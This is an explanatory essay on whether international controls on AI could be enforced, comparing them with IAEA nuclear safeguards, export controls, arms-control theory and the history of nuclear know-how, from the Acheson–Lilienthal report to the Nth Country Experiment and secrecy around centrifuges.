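# Enforcing international controls on AI technology that any country can research, compared with nuclear safeguards

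## What nuclear safeguards check and what technology controls restrict

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body with ties to the United Nations, carries out on civilian nuclear programmes. Its inspectors look for declared nuclear material that a country has diverted from peaceful use, and for material the country never declared. Most countries accept these checks by treaty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reports that policymakers, AI company leaders and technologists have discussed an "IAEA for AI" at length, and that critics have often dismissed the idea as unworkable.

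Nuclear safeguards mostly track material rather than ideas. A reactor needs uranium, which an inspector can weigh. It is less clear what inspectors could check when someone has an idea for training a better AI model, which needs a researcher and some chips to try it on. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that safeguards focus on material because getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both metals are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

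### How an inspection works

The IAEA's standard text for safeguards agreements obliges each government to run a national system of accounts for nuclear material, and the agency builds on those accounts. For every facility, the operator lists the type, quantity, exact location and form (pellets, powder, gas, solution) of the material it holds, and any change since the last report. The government also gives the agency the facility's design, including its layout and the route material takes through it. Since 1992 the agency has asked for the first design information as soon as a government decides to build. Before that, governments could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

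The IAEA's full safeguards procedures start once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, according to the agency's 2022 glossary, so they don't cover ore in a mine. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

Inspectors then compare the records with what they find. At most reactors and fuel stores, the material sits in separate objects such as fuel assemblies, so inspectors count the objects, measure some of them and check the serial numbers. Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases are harder to check. There, inspectors calculate whether the opening stock, plus what came in or was produced, minus what went out, equals the closing stock. The agency calls any difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because instruments have errors and some material stays behind in pipes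 and filters.

A country that wanted to cheat could borrow material from another site for the length of an inspection, or put dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones. Seals and cameras guard against this between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records movements in and out of a room. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes accountancy as the basic measure and seals and surveillance as important complements. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, more than 24,000 seals checked, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

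The agency must finally judge whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is really there, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing from the list. There is no ledger against which to check completeness. The agency's analysts compare what the government has told them with trade data, satellite images, scientific articles and traces of material that inspectors wipe from surfaces. Baker adds that national intelligence agencies pass on tips, which can lead inspectors to a suspect site. According to the glossary, the serious effort on completeness began in 1993, after undeclared material had turned up in some countries that were already under inspection.

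If the analysts find no sign of diversion or hidden activity anywhere in a country, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. According to an EU statement to the agency's board, 75 countries have this conclusion and 63 more are still being evaluated. Even this conclusion provides only "credible" assurance, since absolute assurance is impossible according to the glossary.

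### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so they need a figure for how much missing material matters. They use the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It differs from the critical mass, the least amount that will sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for losses in manufacture.

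Inspectors also need a deadline for detection, which depends on how fast a government could turn stolen material into bomb parts. The IAEA's estimates of that time assume the worst case, in which the government has already built the factories, rehearsed the process on substitute materials and prepared the rest of the bomb. The agency's 2001 glossary gives the resulting detection targets for countries without the broader conclusion. The agency may allow itself more time in countries that have it.

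| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| High enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
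| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A government with everything prepared could turn the most dangerous forms of nuclear material into finished metal weapon parts in ten days, while the agency aims to detect the diversion within a month. The one-month target is still in force. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records a July 2025 letter reminding Iran of it, after war had stopped inspections. The same report puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg in June 2025. At 60%, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

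Inspectors also use the significant quantity to decide how many objects to check. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A government that wanted 8 kg would have to empty eight of them. If inspectors test 250 cans at random, the chance that they miss all eight is about 0.75⁸, or 10%, so they have about a 90% chance of detecting the theft. The 2001 glossary defines 90% as a "high" detection probability and 20% as a "low" one. To reach 20%, inspectors would need to test only about 28 cans.

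In a plant that processes loose material, measurement error limits what accounting can detect. If an operator handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.1%, the accounts would still be uncertain by 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

### The treaty, the protocol and the suppliers

The legal basis for most of this is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It is a bargain between the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) and the other countries that join. The others give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all parties agree to help one another with equipment, materials and scientific information. The five agree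 not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others build them, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the country's territory or under its control anywhere, whether or not the government has declared it. However, a government may arrange with the agency to take material out of safeguards for military uses that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine reactors. The five weapon states do not have to accept inspections, though each has volunteered some civilian sites.

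The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, expands what the IAEA can examine. A country that adopts it reports on its uranium mines and on its manufacture of equipment for enriching uranium or producing plutonium, the latter according to a US government analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. Inspectors can also visit suspect sites with much less political difficulty. As of June 2025, 191 countries had a safeguards agreement in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol (IAEA figures).

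The protocol also covers some research. Under the IAEA's model text, a state provides a general description of its research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of processes from uranium to reactor fuel and waste) and the location of that research, even where the work involves no nuclear material. The definition excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" and work on medical and agricultural uses. A state would therefore declare a laboratory's work on a new enrichment process but not a physicist's work on the theory of the nucleus.

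Restrictions on nuclear equipment and know-how come mainly from the countries that sell them. Two groups of exporting governments, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, publish lists of goods that members should export only on certain conditions. The IAEA belongs to neither group. The Zangger list covers nuclear material and equipment specially designed to process it, and selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buyer's country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also has a second list for dual-use goods (those with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses) and controls on related software and technology.

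### Finding out and making someone comply

Nuclear safeguards verify whether a country keeps the rules. They do not enforce the rules, which would mean making the country comply or penalising it when it does not. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens after inspectors find a violation. They report it to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and each government then has to apply the sanctions at home. The agency cannot punish violators itself, but it does deter violations to some extent, since a government that expects early discovery may decide against trying.

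The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspections. Wasil and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the ban until defectors exposed it.

### Licences, bans and money

Most other sensitive technologies have no international inspectorate, and governments rely on national controls, which are laws restricting what happens under their own jurisdiction. The most common is the export licence. The government publishes a list of items, and anyone who wants to send one abroad must first get permission. The decision depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the stated use. Lists can cover blueprints and software as well as machines. Many exporting countries coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group covering conventional arms and dual-use goods. The group decides by consensus,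 and according to Wasil and colleagues, other members have accused Russia of blocking updates. Members still grant or refuse each licence under their own law. The exporting government has the most control before the goods leave. Afterwards it relies on the buyer's promises and whatever checks the buyer's country allows.

Export controls can also apply to knowledge shared within a country. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, which may need a licence. Letting a foreign colleague read a document can count as a release. The rule exempts published information and most basic research that scientists intend to publish, so it mainly affects proprietary work in companies.

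A research ban forbids the research itself, whoever pays for it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them, but the African and Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties also forbid research on nuclear explosives. A funding ban is milder because it withdraws public money but leaves the research legal. Since 1996, the US Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, though private laboratories may still do this research where state law allows. The effect of a funding ban depends on how much of a field's funding is public.

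Under investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of domestic companies and can block a sale that would transfer sensitive technology. Some governments now also review what their own investors finance abroad. The United States began restricting certain investments in Chinese chip and AI companies in January 2025.

### What goes into an AI model

These tools could apply to AI at several points, because an AI model has several inputs. Developers train a model by having a computer process a large body of data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training takes computing power ("compute"), which specialised chips supply, along with algorithms (the methods of training and running the model), data and skilled people. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. An algorithm may fit into a few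 pages of text or code. Data and finished weights are files, and people can change employers or countries.

Proposals for inspection therefore tend to start with the chips. Krawec's counterpart to the nuclear inventory list is a confidential report of the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to demand it. Baker considers only training that uses industrial numbers of specialised chips.

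Discussions of compute often use two units, FLOP and H100-equivalents. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. H100-equivalents measure stocks of chips. The H100 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a chip with twice its computing power counts as two. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, and because the ratio of their computing power changes with the numerical precision of the calculation.

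To get from one unit to the other, take an H100's peak speed for typical training arithmetic, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of the peak. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per chip per year.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then occupy roughly 8,000 H100s for a year, or 32,000 for three months.

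A significant quantity of plutonium is a fixed amount because the physics of a bomb does not change, whereas the FLOP needed for a given AI capability fall as methods improve (algorithmic progress). Baker therefore suggests that an agreement with a compute threshold should update it over time, so that it keeps covering dangerous training runs as they need less compute.

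## Theories of which technologies can be controlled across borders

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. The group reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, so people usually call its report the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The formal citation is Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

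### Why the 1946 consultants wanted to own the uranium

The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system but unanimously gave up on relying on one. Under the plan most people had in mind, each country would run its own atomic plants for power and promise not to make bombs. But many of the steps from ore to weapon are nearly identical to those for producing power, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator intended. Every government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, and the consultants thought this fear would push governments to cheat first.

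*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also raises practical objections to relying on inspection alone. Its opening section, available online from Atomic Archive, cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and check where scientists (and probably students) worked, and they would see industrial secrets in the process. It argues that able scientists would not want such a dreary job. A body that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its staff could not search for a device if they had never heard of the principle behind it.

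The consultants were hopeful because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. They wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron could have done the same. Thorium, a similar metal, is useful for bombs only to someone who already has a fair amount of uranium. Uranium is not especially rare, but geologists believed that rich deposits form only under special conditions, which limited the area anyone had to watch.

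Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would study atomic explosives. Countries would do other nuclear work under licence, including running small research reactors, producing medical isotopes and carrying out almost all research. Inspectors would look for operations that should not exist, which is much easier than catching the misuse of lawful ones. For example, if only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. The Authority would also do advanced research so that it could recognise new dangers, and it would redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as knowledge changed.

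The United States proposed a version of this to the United Nations in June 1946 as the Baruch Plan, which failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Explanations include the Soviet Union's view of the plan as a way to cement American dominance, Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Acheson's committee also left open how long the United States would go on making bombs, which probably hurt the plan's chances.

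Governments eventually adopted roughly the system the consultants had rejected, in which plants stay under national control and inspectors visit them. The consultants had expected such visits to cause constant friction, which raises the question of why so many governments agreed to them.

### Telling uses apart without exposing secrets

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers an explanation that covers weapons technology in general. Nearly all such technology has civilian uses, so the paper uses two variables to describe how the overlap between military and civilian uses differs from one technology to another.

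In this theory, distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is judged by the technology's physical properties, how far the military and civilian paths of development diverge, how users deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. It is judged by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread further.

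When a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, a government needs closer inspection to detect cheating. Closer inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is highly integrated. Inspectors at a drone factory, for example, may learn how a country builds much of its air force, whereas inspectors at a reactor learn about the reactor. An agreement is feasible if some level of access is enough to catch cheating and still acceptable to the inspected country.

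| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles after 1970 (2 cases) | Agreements with no inspections or restricted ones. Warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections. Nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements. Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 (5 cases) |

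To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that countries have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They found 24 and split them into 29 cases because some technologies changed character over time. For each case, they wrote a historical study, scored both variables as high or low, and compared the scores with what happened when governments tried to negotiate limits.

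The theory's best evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The Americans dropped the demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control. As they took on more military and commercial jobs, and as spacecraft became able to dock with one another, nobody could tell whether a craft was built to repair a satellite or to wreck one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

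Nuclear technology scores low on both variables. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can keep enriching it until it is fit for a bomb, so outsiders cannot tell from a distance which purpose the plant serves. But nuclear technology has few uses, mostly at isolated sites, so inspectors learn little there about the rest of a country's army or industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about secrets beyond it. On this account, the 1946 consultants were right that inspections would have to be intrusive, but they overestimated how much governments would mind.

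Military biotechnology was always hard to distinguish from civilian biotechnology, since the same equipment and germs are useful for vaccines and for weapons. After the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, and especially once genetic engineering began in the 1970s, biotechnology also spread through civilian industry. Governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 anyway. Vaynman and Volpe still count the case as moderate support for their theory, because the convention lacked inspections and the Soviet Union violated it.

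Chemical technology gets the same scores as modern biotechnology. Both are hard to distinguish, little integrated into armed forces and highly integrated into the economy. Yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was mature, was already used to regulation and had few valuable secrets, while biotechnology companies had discoveries to protect and fought inspections. That is plausible, but it means the two scores did not decide the outcome. The scoring also involves a lot of judgement, and the same researchers both scored the technologies and judged whether each outcome fitted. Only two cases fall in the most favourable cell.

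How much access is enough also depends on politics. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, when instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

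AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would need access to the software's inner workings to find signs of military use, and governments would refuse because the same software will run throughout their armies and economies. In a separate table of technologies excluded from the test, they also place semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone. They excluded these two mainly because they are neither weapons nor weapon platforms. Including them would also have made the theory look more accurate, since governments have hardly tried to limit them and each absent treaty would have counted as a correct prediction. Vaynman and Volpe advise restricting what governments do with AI instead of what they possess, although this would mean reacting only after the damage is done.

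Much depends on what an agreement forbids, though. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to work out what software is for. A ban on undeclared training runs above some number of FLOP would make the run itself the violation, like an unauthorised uranium mine under the 1946 plan. Daley applies the theory to this kind of rule and places large training clusters "uneasily between the cases". Thousands of chips with their power supply and cooling are easy to find. But one cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies, and its records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power or how a company organises its most valuable work. Better software for analysing those records would help inspectors infer secrets as well as find hidden runs, so the inspected country might hand over less. A limit on compute therefore reduces the need to tell military from civilian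 uses more than it reduces the risk of exposing secrets.

### Three objections to the nuclear comparison, and the replies

Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear technology altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is too general, has no input that a few countries can withhold, and grows in military value incrementally.

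They point out that AI is more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the atom affects world politics mainly through weapons. AI has uses in every sector, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. Controls on AI that were designed for a weapon would therefore burden much ordinary commerce.

A narrow rule would avoid much of this burden. Baker argues that, with preparation, the main difficulties of checking a rule on large-scale training would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control overcame. Nearly all countries have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. The location of a data centre is less sensitive than that. But the preparation required is substantial, because engineers would first have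 to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them.

Brundage (2025), in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, adds that governments need not agree on everything. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or to make biological weapons easy to build, so governments could set minimum standards for those risks and audit only the organisations with very large amounts of computing power.

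Even under a narrow rule, the same model can do good and harm. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a system which helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and that it has no separate "mode" for each use. They think the line is much clearer for nuclear technology, because a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe, however, score nuclear technology's civilian and military uses as hard to distinguish. The difference comes from which countries one has in mind. An enrichment plant is a warning sign in a country that buys its fuel abroad, but in a country that makes its own fuel the plant is lawful, and inspectors have to watch what it produces.

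The objection about inputs is about excludability, or how far those who have an input can keep it from others. Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can refuse to sell. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China, and expect this dominance to be temporary because controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

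Brundage draws the opposite conclusion from the same supply chain and thinks it is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. This compares suppliers of an input with owners of the finished weapon, and it would be fairer to compare chip factories with enrichment plants. The chip supply chain is still concentrated, and Horowitz and Kahn don't deny it, but they disagree with Brundage about how long the concentration will last and how much it covers. Brundage is cautious about coverage too. He thinks inspectors could probably follow the ten largest data centres, each a multi-billion-dollar investment, but the largest hundred would be much harder to follow and the largest thousand harder still.

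Horowitz and Kahn also make nuclear material sound more excludable than it is. Natural uranium occurs in many countries. Enriched uranium is scarcer, but a country with ore, the right machines and enough skill can make its own, as several did once centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) became available. So nuclear controls have always depended partly on keeping equipment and know-how from spreading, as chip controls do. The two technologies differ more in how easily the finished product spreads. Moving reactors, fuel and scientists across borders is slow and fairly visible, while Klyman and Piliero stress that almost nothing can stop an AI model from spreading after its developer releases it. Chip controls can limit who trains new models, but they do little to stop people copying existing ones.

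The last objection is that countries benefit from AI by degrees, whereas they either have a nuclear weapon or don't, and even a crude one changes how others treat them. A better version of AI gives more advantage, but an older one is still useful, as with engines or electricity. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting lead, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

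Arms control has dealt with matters of degree before, as in the American and Soviet treaties that Baker reviews, which capped the numbers and types of weapons that both sides already had. Such a cap can also tolerate small evasions. If the value of AI grows gradually with computing power, a hidden cluster with 1% of the permitted computing power gains its owner little, whereas 8 kg of hidden plutonium may be enough for a bomb. Time is a harder problem. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, which would have left other countries a year to respond. Brundage says that the equivalent period for AI might be months, hours or even seconds, and that nobody knows yet. Good inspection also wouldn't settle how to respond. Israel and the United States bombed Iran even though almost no one doubted the IAEA's main findings about the country in 2025.

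### Knowledge that stays with people

Research on bomb design suggests that some technical knowledge is hard to copy, contrary to what Horowitz and Kahn assume. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) drew on designers' recollections and on the history of how the weapons spread. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy in documents. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. People pass it on largely by working together.

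MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example is the wartime bomb project. Its physicists expected making plutonium and enriched uranium to be the hard part, and thought designing the bomb would be straightforward. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all designers retired without training successors, the world would have "uninvented" nuclear weapons in a limited sense, because a later team would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it.

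In 1946, Acheson's committee estimated that if the United States disclosed enough technical information for the UN talks to proceed, a country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five years might save up to one year. It would still need the remaining time for industry, materials and learning by doing.

However, tacit knowledge can become explicit. In *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, Shariati (2008) gives the example of the fabric gloves that workers need when they assemble centrifuges. This was tacit knowledge until the Physics Today article made it public. Shariati concludes that a policy of guarding tacit knowledge would soon also have to cover journals, conferences and the internet, and would divide humanity into those allowed to know and those not allowed.

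AI research also depends on unwritten knowledge, but this seems easier to recover than a bomb designer's. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) sorts what is missing from AI papers into three kinds: details visible in the code of related papers, choices that a researcher can settle only by running the program, and habits common to a field, such as standard ways of preparing data. It aims to automate the recovery of all three. Unlike a bomb designer, an AI researcher who guesses wrong can correct the program and run it again, perhaps the same day. That advantage shrinks if each run needs thousands of chips for weeks.

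People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, and argues that confidentiality agreements may protect specific secrets but not general skill. Specific secrets leak too, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes them as often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. If the leading developers stopped both publishing and leaking, outsiders would have to rely on openly shared work, perhaps several months behind. A government with a plan for those months could use the delay, but it is far too short to keep the technology from other countries.

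### Two models of a dangerous discovery

These arguments lead to different expectations about national controls. Two simple models, which use invented numbers, illustrate the difference.

In the one-discovery model, an idea is dangerous as soon as anyone finds it, because others can copy and use it cheaply. Suppose *n* countries permit the research and each has a chance *p* of making the discovery in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

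1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten permissive countries and a 5% chance in each, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40% a year.

| Countries that permit the research | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% |
| 1 | 5% | 40% |

Persuading half of the countries to ban the research would barely lower the chance that it succeeds somewhere within ten years. Even if only one country continued, that chance would be 40%. Controls would have to be almost universal and cover research that may need only a few people.

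This result depends on the assumption that each country's chance is independent of the others'. If a ban drives researchers to permissive countries, *p* rises there. But scientists also build on one another's work, so a ban in the countries with the largest research communities might slow research everywhere. If it cut the yearly chance in each of the ten other countries from 5% to 2%, the combined chance would fall from 40% to 18%. National controls can therefore delay the technology somewhat, even in this model.

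In the scale model, an idea matters only to someone who can use it on a large scale. Suppose using it takes 100,000 advanced chips, and only three countries have that many or can supply them. Researchers elsewhere may find the idea and publish it, but they can't do much with it. If the three countries keep effective controls, it doesn't matter that other governments have none. The remaining risk is that somebody gets access to enough chips anyway, by smuggling them or renting them over a network. If the chance of that is 10% a year, the total risk once the idea is known is also roughly 10% a year, however many countries permit the research.

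Algorithmic progress gradually turns the scale model into the one-discovery model. Let *N* be the number of chips the idea needs today, *M* the number an outsider can gather, and *h* the time in which better methods halve the need. The controls then hold for about

*h* × log₂(*N* / *M*).

If the idea requires 100,000 chips, an outsider can gather 10,000, and the requirement halves every year, the controls last 3.3 years. If the requirement halves every two years, they last 6.6 years. A smuggler who gathers 20,000 chips shortens this by one year in the first case and two years in the second.

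This is why some proposals restrict research as well as compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would ban some research on the grounds that better methods can make an AI more capable without more training FLOP. It would also ban work on making AI chips outside the tracking system and could cover efforts to train AI efficiently on consumer hardware. In the formula, the bans on methods are meant to lengthen *h* and the bans on hardware to keep *M* low. The draft suggests that governments begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to stay within the law and keep their jobs. But restricting research faces the same difficulty as in the one-discovery model, since a few researchers in one permissive country could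 still shorten *h* for everyone.

AI that does research complicates both models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that anyone automating forbidden research would probably need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. The chance of discovery would then depend on computing power as well as people, so controlling chips would also slow the development of ideas.

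Which theory fits AI better is an empirical question. The answer partly depends on how much compute researchers used to find the most important methods. If they used only a few chips, a ban in a few countries would leave researchers in many others able to do the same work. It also depends on whether methods that work in small experiments still work in large models. If researchers can find out only by running the large model, the countries with enough chips to do so control both the discovery of new methods and their use.

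The speed of copying is also informative. If developers with few chips regularly match the leaders within months, *h* is short or secrets leak quickly, and either would favour the one-discovery model. If they stay behind for years even though the leaders publish their methods, they probably lack scale. Records of smuggled and rented chips would show how large *M* is.

Finally, how long controls on chips remain useful depends on whether the danger comes from a fixed level of ability or from being ahead. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. As methods improve, that ability will need fewer chips, so controls can only delay the day when a developer in an uncontrolled country has enough. If the danger is that one country gains a decisive military lead, chips stay important for longer, because the country with the most chips can use the improved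 methods too.

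## The record of nuclear safeguards and the spread of nuclear know-how

Nuclear history is long enough to test some of these arguments. Scientists in many countries could study nuclear physics, but governments tried to keep secret the most useful results, which were how to design a bomb and how to make the uranium or plutonium for it.

### A bomb designed from published sources

In spring 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began testing whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which country would be the next ("Nth") to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, describes the rules. Two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had to produce a credible design from published literature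 alone. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's reactions gave them hints. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

They chose an implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. They could have finished designing a simpler uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type much sooner, but they thought implosion had more potential and was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers said that a real government might care more about speed. They completed the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. After their final briefing, they learned that the bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

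The experiment stopped at a paper design, so it didn't test the practical skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi consider hard to copy. James Frank, who edited the project's report, put the designers in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The designers said they could not design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions.

Still, designing the bomb cost far less than making the plutonium. The project's cost estimate assumed facilities that could make five to ten weapons a year. Producing 50 kg of plutonium would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants. These would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. A government that hid all its weapons designs would have done little to stop the spread of weapons if it had also sold reactors without inspections. The comparison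 with AI depends on whether a new training method is more like the design, which three people could work out, or the plutonium, which required large facilities.

### The attempt to keep centrifuges secret

In the 1950s a country that wanted enriched uranium needed a gaseous diffusion plant, which used hundreds or thousands of megawatts of electricity. Centrifuges promised to use far less. Drawing on declassified documents, Burr (2015) describes a February 1960 report by Union Carbide, which ran a nuclear laboratory for the US government. The company estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need only about four megawatts and would not be too difficult to build in secret. It also estimated that a highly industrialised country such as West Germany or Sweden could be producing bomb-grade uranium in about five years, a country such as Brazil or Israel in about six and a half, and one such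 as Cuba or Egypt in about eight with outside help. Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission thought that about 20 countries could build a plant making enough uranium for ten weapons a year.

The United States had already tried to block centrifuge sales. In 1954 Brazil ordered three small centrifuges from a German company, but the Allied authorities who still controlled West Germany's nuclear exports stopped the sale. Brazil got the centrifuges a few years later, once West Germany controlled those exports itself. By then an American official described them as slightly obsolete, and the sale caused little concern.

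In 1960 the United States asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to make new centrifuge research a state secret. Britain had already done so. West Germany and the Netherlands agreed with the aim, but their secrecy rules depended on one another. German law did not allow the government to classify research that the British or Dutch left open. West Germany had also promised not to make nuclear weapons, and its officials feared that secrecy would look like a hidden weapons programme. Companies might demand compensation for their investments. One American diplomat also expected German industry to suspect a plot to protect American sales of reactor fuel.

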